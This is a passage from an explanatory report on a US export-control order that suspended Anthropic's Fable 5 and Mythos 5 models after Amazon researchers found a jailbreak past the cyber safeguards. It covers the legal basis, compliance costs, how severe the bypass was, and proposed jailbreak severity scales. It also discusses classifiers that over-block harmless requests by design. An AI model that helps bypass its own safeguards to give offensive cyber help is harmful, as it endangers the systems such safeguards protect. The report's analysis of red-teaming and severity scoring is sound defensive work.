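The Harvard Law Review essay considers sanctions law an even weaker legal basis, although it already restricts some cloud services to Russia. The emergency-powers statute that supports sanctions protects "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The Treasury's sanctions office also has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

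### Had Congress given the department this power?

Five months before the June order, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to an item as well as its export. The vote on 12 January 2026 was 369 to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The new power would apply when officials determined that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

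The bill suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing statute fell short. The sponsors of the Senate version said in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Sen. McCormick, 2025) that the 2018 law did not explicitly address remote access. But lawmakers sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and one chamber's vote doesn't change the meaning of an existing law. A bigger problem for the government is that BIS itself had pressed for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed new authority, as WilmerHale notes.

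Latham & Watkins (2026) reported that the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and it was still a proposal in mid-November. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach a different measure, the AI Overwatch Act, to the annual defence bill. That act includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. As reported, it concerns access to chips, so it would not settle whether BIS can control a foreigner's conversation with a model in Virginia.

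The November rule on chips leaves the same gap. WilmerHale thinks BIS appears to be claiming wider authority, since the rule restricts a kind of remote service that the bureau once said was outside its rules. But the rule requires a licence for chips that BIS already controls, when someone knows they are going to a data centre that will give a restricted company more than a set amount of computing power. The bureau can therefore regulate the destination of an identifiable item, whereas only the model's answer moved when a customer used Fable 5.

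### The lawsuit that ended early

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in the United States that builds software for litigators, tried to get a ruling by suing in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada, whom the order would have barred from using Fable 5 even if Anthropic had been able to keep it running for Americans.

Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and forbid its enforcement. The company described the harm as existential, saying it had "lost the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously". Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's chief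 executive, Arthur Rothrock, asking what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims after Lutnick lifted the order. Legion had sued two weeks earlier. Anthropic had chosen to negotiate, and its spokesperson responded to the suit by saying the company was grateful to the administration for its work on a solution. An 18-day emergency order can do a lot of damage and still end before a court reviews it, especially when the company that received it needs the government's goodwill.

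### What review did the order get inside government?

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, took questions about the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one. He said "is informed" letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

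Kessler was describing the usual procedure for these letters, and he may well be right about it. His answer is less satisfying on section 4817, which the members of Congress believed required the department to consult other agencies before it acted. It is also odd that the larger decision went through the lighter procedure. An ordinary licence application concerns particular exports by one company, while this letter covered every foreign user of two models. Other parts of the government did take part informally, as when Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke to Amodei by phone that Friday. But a call about whether to withdraw a model doesn't oblige anyone to examine the legal basis or record an objection.

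The November rule shows that other departments can have a large role when the administration wants them to. BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale took the phrase as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule. A review is meant to bring out that sort of disagreement.

Democratic Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about reports that a warning from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he replied, adding that the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. When she asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre, and that the government makes independent assessments. S&P Global's account includes no finding by CAISI about Fable 5. The only published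 description of the centre's view is Anthropic's own favourable summary.

Members of both parties objected to how BIS was working. Jayapal was concerned about ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of open rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican from Texas, asked more broadly whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before increasing its enforcement budget, which BIS wanted to raise from $122 million to $301 million. Kessler answered that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

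The letter of 18 June was also bipartisan, with two Democrats and two Republicans putting 12 questions to Lutnick. They asked for the technical evaluations and red-team reports that supported the order, and who had prepared them. They also asked whether other public models had the same abilities, whether the department had judged every model by the same standard, and whether it would use public rulemaking if it meant to apply such controls generally. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting, so secrecy alone was not a reason to refuse. The department doesn't appear to have published a reply, and Kessler's testimony three weeks after their deadline answered only a few of the questions.

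Without those answers, other developers have to guess what the standard is. Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, describes two possibilities in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026). Officials might restrict a model only when it adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, or they might restrict any model with a sensitive ability, however common that ability is. Hoefer argues that the choice has large consequences because nearly every frontier model can do something sensitive. He sees a case for the broader approach, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, and waiting for proof may mean acting too late. But he objects that enforcement decisions can accumulate until they work like a rule that nobody has debated.

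Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models and that, for now, companies should look to the executive order of 2 June. Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked what would happen if the next developer didn't come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was treating the June order as a power BIS could use again, although no court had confirmed that BIS had it.

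## Why did an order about foreigners shut the models for everyone?

Lutnick's letter of 12 June required Anthropic, with immediate effect, to get a licence before serving anyone foreign, but it did not tell the company to cut off Americans at home. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because, it later said, it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". That explanation is convincing for the first night but less so for the 18 days that followed, when the company had time to build a narrower restriction.

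### Who counted as foreign

Chip companies that received "is informed" letters could comply more easily than Anthropic. Those letters covered specific counterparties, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, so a seller could check each buyer against a short list of names and sell to everyone else. Anthropic could serve a person only after establishing that the person was not foreign.

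The letter, as News Times carried it, covered both destinations abroad and foreign people anywhere.

Location data helps with the first part. A company can usually estimate a user's country from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The estimate fails when someone uses a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user in Moscow appear to be in Miami.

Location is almost useless for the second part. The rules exempt US citizens, green-card holders and protected people such as refugees, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. They cover every other foreigner in the country, including tourists, students, researchers and diplomats. If two Germans worked at neighbouring desks in Boston, one with a green card and the other on a work visa, Anthropic could serve only the first, but it couldn't tell them apart by their internet connections.

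The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that Anthropic's sign-up form did not ask for nationality, and says that no company can use location to block "a foreign-born engineer" in its San Francisco office. That example is slightly inaccurate, because the test isn't birthplace. Under the order, an engineer born in Mumbai who had since become a US citizen was free to use Fable 5.

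Some cases were unclear even with full information about the user. The letter's wording may have barred access for an American travelling in Paris, although Anthropic described the order as covering foreign nationals. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that "foreign person" also includes organisations incorporated outside the United States, so an American citizen working through a London employer's account was using a foreign customer's account.

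### Requests that arrive through other software

Even a perfect sign-up form would have covered only the people who sign up with Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that compliance extends beyond direct logins to requests from other companies' software, internal tools and autonomous agents.

To find out whether a doctor using a clinic's note-taking software is a foreign person, the developer would have to ask the software firm, which would have to ask the clinic. Each request to the model would then have to include the answer. If the software firm buys access through a cloud reseller, the question would have to pass through that company too.

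Agents make this harder. An agent is a program that carries out a task by sending a model many requests in a row, sometimes overnight or for a whole team. If two Americans and a Canadian share the results, someone has to decide whether the agent's request counts as access by a foreign person, and Lutnick's letter, as published, gives no guidance on that.

Anthropic's own foreign staff were the easiest group to identify, because an employer has records of its employees' right to work.

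### Why a cautious company switches everything off

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 users, and an order like Lutnick's bars 400,000 of them. A hastily built check that stopped 99% of the barred users would be impressive, but it would still let 4,000 through, and each could be a violation.

The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section sets the maximum civil fine for each violation of the export control act at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* raises the fixed amount to $374,474. That figure is still current because White House budget director Russell Vought told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. A government shutdown had left him without the inflation data needed to update them.

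For 4,000 violations, the maximum fine comes to about $1.5 billion.

If each user pays $20 a month (also an invented figure), screening users instead of shutting down would save the company about $7.2 million in revenue from the 600,000 permitted users over 18 days. The maximum fine is roughly 200 times as large. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would still leave 400 violations and a possible $150 million in fines. The maximum fine would fall to the level of the revenue only if the check stopped all but 19 of the 400,000 barred users.

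A fine near the maximum is very unlikely. The department must first give notice and offer a hearing, and the act lets it base fines on the seriousness of the violation, the company's culpability and its cooperation. A company that screened in good faith and reported its mistakes would have a decent case for a small fine or none. But even a 1% chance of the maximum is an expected loss of $15 million, about twice the revenue the company was trying to protect.

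The number of violations could also be higher than 4,000, because the penalty section does not explain how to count them for an online service. Officials might try to count each request, and one person can send dozens in an afternoon.

A wilful violation also carries a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. An executive who keeps the service running despite knowing that a check misses thousands of people gives prosecutors an argument that the violation was wilful, though the argument might not succeed. The department can also ban a company from exporting controlled items. Anthropic, last valued at more than $900 billion, had confidentially filed to go public only weeks before, which gave it another reason to avoid an open-ended legal risk.

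Lost subscriptions understate what a shutdown costs the company, since some customers never come back. The bigger omission is the disruption to the 600,000 permitted users, which affects the company's decision only if they stop paying or complain loudly enough. A company can therefore make a sensible choice for itself that imposes a large compliance burden on people the government never meant to restrict.

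### Could Anthropic have complied more narrowly?

The law firms Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and HSF Kramer say Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, but by the company's account that deadline passed before the letter arrived. Even the few hours between the letter and the shutdown were too short to build much.

The table compares four narrower methods. The times are rough estimates and do not come from Anthropic.

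| Method | In 90 minutes | In a week | In a month | Whom it would still let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking by country | Probably feasible on the company's own website and API | Matching blocks at cloud resellers, plus blocks on known VPN addresses | Little further gain | Foreigners in the United States and some VPN users |
| Self-declaration | Perhaps a tick box on the website | Tick boxes in every app and new terms for business customers | Spot checks on suspicious accounts | Anyone willing to lie |
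| Identity checks | Not feasible | A trial with a small group | A working check for individuals who agree to it | People with forged papers or shared accounts, and users of other firms' software |
| Verified business customers only | A few phone calls | Written assurances from some large American firms | Perhaps several hundred firms | Foreign staff whom an employer overlooks |

Blocking by country could not have satisfied the letter, because every foreign student and visiting engineer in the United States would have kept access. It would, however, have been the quickest option and would have cut off most users abroad.

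Self-declaration is easy to implement, and a false answer would at least shift some of the blame to the user. However, Lutnick said he was worried about foreign military intelligence, and an intelligence officer would lie, so self-declaration would mostly keep out honest people.

Identity checks are the only method here that tests nationality directly. A user might upload a US passport or a green card, but many citizens have no passport, and an ordinary driving licence doesn't prove citizenship or permanent residence. The company would also have to protect a large store of sensitive documents. R Street correctly notes that the identity rules for banks don't legally apply to AI companies, but an AI company could still use the banks' methods. Anthropic may have been considering something similar. HSF Kramer reports that the company updated its privacy policy so that it can collect citizenship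 and nationality data, and presumes the aim was to comply with the order.

Serving only verified businesses looks like the most practical of the four. An American company knows its employees and can promise in writing that only permitted ones will use the model. This method would have excluded individuals and most small firms, and required each customer to determine which of its staff were permitted.

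None of these methods could stop a permitted user from passing the model's answers on to someone else.

Applying for a licence would have been difficult too. Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), licensing depends on the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A company serving millions of strangers cannot easily state that country for each of them, as an employer can for a particular foreign engineer it has hired. The letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo published also included a request that Lutnick provide the criteria and timetable for a licence.

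Separating foreign users from the rest was very probably impossible on the evening of 12 June, but a partial service for American businesses seems achievable within two or three weeks. R Street's conclusion that the order made compliance "completely impossible" therefore goes too far if it means any compliance short of a shutdown.

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. Mayer Brown attributes to the company the claim that it couldn't feasibly separate foreign users from American ones, while S&P Global gives the difficulty of doing so at scale as the reason for the shutdown. Neither reports an independent check of Anthropic's account systems. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that shutting off access "may also serve a political purpose". A worldwide shutdown drew more attention to the order than a quiet block on foreign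 accounts would have.

Anthropic's public statements do not explain why it didn't restore Fable 5 to some American businesses during the 18 days, but there are innocent explanations. On 12 June Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible, so it may have expected the problem to end before a nationality check was ready. Its engineers were also busy with the new classifier that officials wanted, and a half-working check might have produced violations during delicate talks.

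### What the exemption of 26 June changed

Anthropic's explanation is harder to apply to Mythos 5. Only Project Glasswing partners could use the model, so the company knew every customer organisation and could tell which were American. But it didn't know which of their employees were foreign. An American bank's security team may include people on work visas, and under the original letter each of those people needed a licence.

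The exemption of 26 June removed this difficulty by covering the foreign employees of listed organisations. Anthropic then had to check only whether an account belonged to a listed organisation, which a computer can do instantly. Employers already issue logins to their staff and close them when people leave. The government could also vet about a hundred organisations far more easily than Anthropic could vet everyone in them.

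Axios reports that the Commerce Department evaluated the "diversion risks" before Lutnick decided that the safeguards were adequate. So after two weeks, the department accepted that a foreign analyst at a trusted company could use the more powerful of the two models, which makes it harder to see why the first letter had to cover such people. The government could reply that it needed those two weeks to choose the organisations and obtain commitments from Anthropic. That would justify a temporary stop, but a list of existing partners prepared before the launch could have shortened it considerably.

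The design had several limits:

- A list of organisations can't easily accommodate a public service with individual subscribers, such as Fable 5.
- It left foreign governments and companies waiting, and Semafor reported that they did not know when they would get access.
- The published wording mentions employees. It doesn't say whether contractors or staff at a foreign subsidiary counted, although many security teams rely on both.
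- An organisation could use the model but could not safely depend on it, since Lutnick could still change the list. The other requirements stayed "in effect until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

The exemption also relied on trust in each organisation. A spy employed by a listed company would have passed, as would a careless employee who shared a login. Nationality screening has similar gaps, since a citizen can also spy, but an employer can at least notice unusual behaviour.

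### What customer firms had to do

While Anthropic negotiated, its customers had to work out where they had used the models. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few firms can have tested it for long before choosing it. But Greenberg Traurig warned that some integrations automatically adopt the latest model. A firm might have moved to Fable 5 without anyone there deciding to.

Customers first had to find every connection to the suspended models. Searching their code for "Fable 5" would miss software that used an alias, a label such as "latest" that the provider can point to a new model. It would also miss fallback rules, which send a request to a second model when the first fails. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check both, along with test systems and any outside supplier that might still route requests to a suspended model.

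The next step was rerouting work to another model. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a firm could often switch to Opus 4.8 by changing a setting, but deciding whether it was allowed to switch was harder. A hospital supplier, for example, may have promised its clients to use a particular model, or may have to validate a new one before it handles patients' data. Greenberg Traurig lists internal policies, customer commitments, data restrictions and sector rules among the things to review before a switch.

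The firm also advised customers to list everyone who had been able to use the models, including contractors and affiliates, by user, business unit and country. They were to check whether any of these people were foreign nationals, and to keep records of when access stopped and what replaced the models.

Lutnick addressed his letter only to Anthropic, but the U.S. Code makes it unlawful to aid or permit a prohibited export as well as to carry one out. A customer that let foreign staff reach a controlled model through its own tools might therefore have been liable. That risk was largely theoretical for new requests while both models were off. It would have become real if Anthropic had restored service only to Americans, because each customer would then have had to control which of its own users could reach the models.

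That partial service would also have split mixed teams like Legion's. HSF Kramer warns that American members of multinational teams may not be authorised to share such tools with foreign colleagues.

When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, customers had to decide whether to undo the rerouting. The Commerce Department could still reimpose the licence requirement, so a careful firm had reason to keep its second model ready.

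## How serious was the flaw, and who should judge?

The public evidence suggests that the flaw in Fable 5 was minor, but nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic. The company tested the particular results that Amazon's researchers had obtained. Officials worried about what else the same technique might unlock, but don't appear to have published any tests of that.

### Which other models could do the same?

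Anthropic checked whether less capable models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and reproduce its one demonstration of an exploit. It reported two results:

- Many of them could find the same vulnerabilities. It named its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download.
- Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It listed eight: those three, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and four more of its own, including the small and cheap Haiku 4.5.

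If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 didn't keep those vulnerabilities from anyone, because an attacker could have found them with Kimi K2.7, which no order could recall. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* calls the jailbreak minor at most, but acknowledges "very limited knowledge of the specifics".

Anthropic attributes the bypass to how it sets its classifiers. They block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request has to look very innocent to get through. The company calls this over-blocking a "safety margin", and it gave Fable 5 a much larger one than any earlier model. Anthropic says that Amazon's technique unblocked only requests within this margin, and that these were for routine defensive work.

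Anthropic's own rules make the demonstration harder to dismiss. In July Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited**, such as building ransomware.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing and exploit development.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find.
- **Benign**, such as debugging.

The vulnerabilities Amazon found fit Anthropic's low-risk group if weaker models could find them too. But Anthropic also says it blocks automatic exploit generation, and it puts exploit development in the high-risk group. Researchers often write a short demonstration to prove that a flaw is real, so the code in Amazon's report may have been harmless, but it was still close to something Anthropic had meant to stop.

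### What the comparison leaves open

If David Sacks was right that the jailbreak got past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from Mythos, it could have given any subscriber a usable cyberweapon. The few vulnerabilities Amazon found would then be only a sample of what the jailbreak could do, and their small number would not show that the flaw was minor.

A later test shows how much difference safeguards can make. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran a newer model, Opus 5.5, five times on each of ten challenges requiring multi-stage cyber operations. With the public safeguards on, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the safeguards set for professionals approved to run test attacks, the classifiers blocked none, and the model completed 34. The test involved a different model and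 no jailbreak, so it can't be used to judge how serious the June flaw was, but it does show why officials might worry about any hole in the safeguards of a model like this.

A fairly simple experiment could show which account is right. Testers would collect vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't, then use Amazon's technique to try to make the original Fable 5 find them. If it did, the government's fear was justified, but if the classifiers still stopped it, Anthropic was right to call the bypass minor. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capabilities, but it doesn't describe a test of this kind.

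It also leaves out how much help the weaker models needed. Suppose Fable 5 reported three flaws and all three were real, while a weaker model reported the same three among 200 false leads. Both models "could identify" the vulnerabilities, but an attacker using the weaker one would need an expert to sort the list. A tester who already knows where a flaw is can also direct a weak model to it, which an attacker can't do.

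The bigger gap in the government's case is that officials haven't publicly named a vulnerability or type of attack that the jailbreak made possible for the first time. They may have classified evidence. Techzine quotes a claim that the NSA had Mythos breaking into classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours", but that claim is about what Mythos can do without Fable 5's safeguards. It doesn't show that Amazon's technique let anyone do the same.

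### What Amazon and CAISI have said

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, published *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* on 30 June. In it, chief information security officer Amy Herzog wrote that the most important purpose of the guardrails was to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". She said her company's red team had helped improve Fable 5's protections and that the latest version didn't give adversaries significant new capabilities.

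Herzog didn't say how serious the original finding was or whether it justified the order. Her assurance covers only the repaired model. Amazon also had reasons to be tactful, since it owns part of Anthropic and was about to start selling Fable 5 again.

CAISI's favourable verdict on the safeguards is still available only through Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats the verdict and attributes it to the company. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay by a security practitioner, says CAISI independently verified that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. But Anthropic gave the 99% figure as its own and reported CAISI's opinion only of the safeguards in general. Even a first-hand statement of that opinion wouldn't settle how bad the June flaw was, because safeguards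 can be very strong overall and still have one serious hole.

### The new classifier and its false alarms

The new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts, but an attacker can try again. If it stopped exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. However, 100 blocked requests would give Anthropic a good reason to close the account. The company also says that in the few cases the classifier misses, the model's answer isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

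The figure applies only to the reported technique. A new phrasing of the request might do better or worse. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks, and Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. If he is right, no developer can build the unbreakable safeguards that officials reportedly demanded.

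Anthropic hasn't said how many more false alarms the new classifier causes, but a hypothetical example shows how they can add up. If 100 out of a million coding requests come from attackers, a classifier that catches 99 of those and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones would stop about 5,000 harmless requests, or roughly 98% of everything it blocks.

Those people still get an answer, because Opus 4.8 handles the request instead. That may be good enough for a simple bug, but the customer has paid for a stronger model. The Resilient Cyber essay describes how its author was using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks when his question triggered the classifier and the older model answered.

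By October Anthropic had a partial remedy for security professionals. Help Net Security describes a programme with three tiers, each with fewer blocks than the last:

- **Defense Access** is for teams that investigate incidents or look for flaws in systems they own or maintain. Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days.
- **Red Team Access** adds authorised simulated attacks. Reviews may take a few weeks, and individual researchers can't apply.
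- **Specialized Access** is for a small group allowed to test systems such as power grids and interbank networks. Anthropic reviews these applicants together with the US government.

In the test of Opus 5.5, the classifiers interrupted 46 of the 50 attempts even under Defense Access. The test consisted of attack-like operations that this tier doesn't cover, so the interruptions weren't necessarily false alarms. The programme also does little for an ordinary programmer whose debugging request looks suspicious, since she isn't a security professional and probably won't apply.

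### A scale for jailbreaks

In June there was no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Software security has had one for nearly two decades, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic and its Glasswing partners drafted something similar for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Anthropic published the draft in early July. It has four criteria:

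| Criterion | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available | Nothing new | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
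| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and prompting skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeping it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

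Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in handling AI models. One jailbreak might require a highly skilled prompter but produce work that impresses professional hackers, while another might require no skill but produce something from a beginners' tutorial.

To use the scale, an assessor first scores capability gain, from 0 to 4. If the score is 0, the assessment stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor scores the remaining criteria, adds up the points and converts the total into a level:

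- CJS-0: none, or "informational"
- CJS-1: low
- CJS-2: medium
- CJS-3: high
- CJS-4: critical

Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak produced a new and critical flaw in widely used software, if no quick repair exists, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other known ones.

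Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples of jailbreak ratings. Anthropic gives CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to a prompt that yields a database attack found in common tutorials.

### Scoring the June flaw twice

The scores below are estimates. The first column uses Anthropic's account of the flaw. The second assumes that Sacks was right and the technique gave access to the full abilities of Mythos.

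| Criterion | On Anthropic's facts | On the government's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models matched the results | 4, because Mythos can outperform nearly all human experts |
| Breadth | Low: one kind of task | High: cyber tasks in general |
| Ease of weaponisation | High: Anthropic called the bypass simple | High, for the same reason |
| Discoverability | Disputable | Disputable, and higher if a hostile group already had the technique |
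| Result | CJS-0 | Near the top, probably CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

The difference comes from capability gain. On Anthropic's account of the facts, capability gain scores zero, which ends the assessment before the other criteria count. The two accounts also differ on breadth, again because they disagree about whether the technique released one routine ability or everything behind the safeguards.

The rule about zero also affects how much Anthropic's arguments of 12 June count. If other models could do the same, the score falls to zero. But if the capability gain is at least 1, the bypass's simplicity would raise the score, because a simple bypass is easier to find and use. The assessor's choice between 0 and 1 therefore matters far more than the choice between 1 and 2.

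According to Mitchell, a jailbreak can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires. Even if a weaker model eventually reaches the same answer, the stronger one may still have made the task easier. To justify a zero in June, Anthropic would need to show that the weaker models were about as quick and reliable as Fable 5, and it hasn't published figures comparing them.

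The facts support conflicting scores for discoverability. Amazon found the technique within days of the launch, and if it was as simple as Anthropic claimed, others might soon have found it too, which suggests a high score. But Amazon reported it privately, and the draft gives a zero when a trusted reporter keeps a technique secret. The sensible reading gives secrecy little weight when a technique is easy to rediscover.

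### Should developers grade their own failures?

Anthropic has a strong interest in low scores, because a high one might bring another order. A developer's definitions can affect the outcome. In June, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. The spokesperson said a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. Anthropic may well have been right about that case, but under this definition, a developer that judges the help to be trivial can say that no jailbreak happened, and outsiders have trouble checking.

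Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors keeping their own vulnerability scores, which some do. Its author would rather move the work to a body with wider membership, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards and is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities called AIVSS. He discloses that he is a founding member of the AIVSS project. The project also includes people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the NSA, so the developers would still have a voice, but others could outvote them.

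The best argument for letting developers do the scoring is that they have access outsiders lack. Only Anthropic can easily run Fable 5 with and without its classifiers. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that outsiders who test the public version are measuring a system whose classifiers Anthropic can retune at any time. A published scale also lets others challenge a score criterion by criterion. The rule against lowering a calculated level removes one way of cheating, but a developer can still choose convenient scores before the level is calculated.

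Outsiders can measure some things without a developer's help. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. These estimates are a useful check on a developer's claim that its safeguards are strong, but they don't measure how much harm a particular jailbreak would do.

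CAISI seems best placed to assess a dispute like the one in June. It had access to the models and can presumably see intelligence that a private laboratory can't. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so it would be assessing the grounds for its own department's decision. Publishing its scores, with reasons for each criterion and a classified annex where necessary, would make that conflict of interest easier to tolerate.

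### When the baseline moves

A jailbreak can go from critical to harmless without anyone fixing it. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have scored highly, because no other tool could find it. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same output adds nothing and the jailbreak scores zero.

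This is reasonable for deciding whether to restrict one model, because taking Fable 5 away achieves little if an attacker can switch to something equally good. But it lets the least careful developer lower everybody's scores. If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak that gives the same help on a rival's model becomes "informational", even though the world has become more dangerous.

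Assessors would also have to decide whether jailbroken versions of other models count as available tools. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, to help with cyberattacks. If the jailbroken model counts, a failure at OpenAI could excuse one at Anthropic. If someone other than the developers maintained a dated list of comparison tools, the baseline would at least be visible.

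### When low scores add up

A cyberattack usually takes several steps, such as finding a flaw, exploiting it and moving through the network. An attacker might use a different narrow jailbreak for each step. Each jailbreak could rate CJS-1 even if together they did serious damage.

Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise the severity level when jailbreaks work together, but this helps only if one person sees all the reports. Anthropic's programme rewards people who report jailbreaks of Fable 5, but an attacker could use Fable 5 for one step and a competitor's model for the next. To catch such combinations, developers would need to share low-scoring findings with each other as well as alarming ones.

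Resilient Cyber raises the related objection that the four criteria ignore where a model is running. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is a much smaller problem than the same jailbreak of an AI agent that controls a company's servers. The difference matters a good deal to businesses deciding what to fix first, but it mattered less in June, when officials feared that attackers would use the public model against targets of their choice.

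According to Resilient Cyber, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS scores, which don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. Whether anyone is exploiting a jailbreak would matter too, especially if officials ever used severity scores to trigger action.

### Revisions since July

Anthropic applies the four criteria in its draft to jailbreaks that researchers submit through HackerOne, according to *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal. Its author, Chema Alonso, welcomes the change from many jailbreak papers, which test jailbreaks only against standard sets of forbidden prompts and so reveal little about real harm.

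By early November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, had released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it. The Forum uses nearly the same four criteria, each scored from 0 to 3, and keeps the moving baseline.

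The main change is that capability gain now sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating. Under Anthropic's draft, assessors just add up the points once capability gain is above zero. A jailbreak that offers a small advantage but is public, broad and easy to use can therefore outscore one that offers an enormous advantage but is still secret. A ceiling should prevent that. The Forum also stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, and that developers should handle it through their ordinary policies.

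The new version wouldn't have settled the argument in June, but both sides would have known which tests to run. The Forum gives the top score for capability gain when a jailbroken model performs like one without safeguards, which is close to what Sacks alleged. It gives zero when the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, which is what Anthropic maintains.

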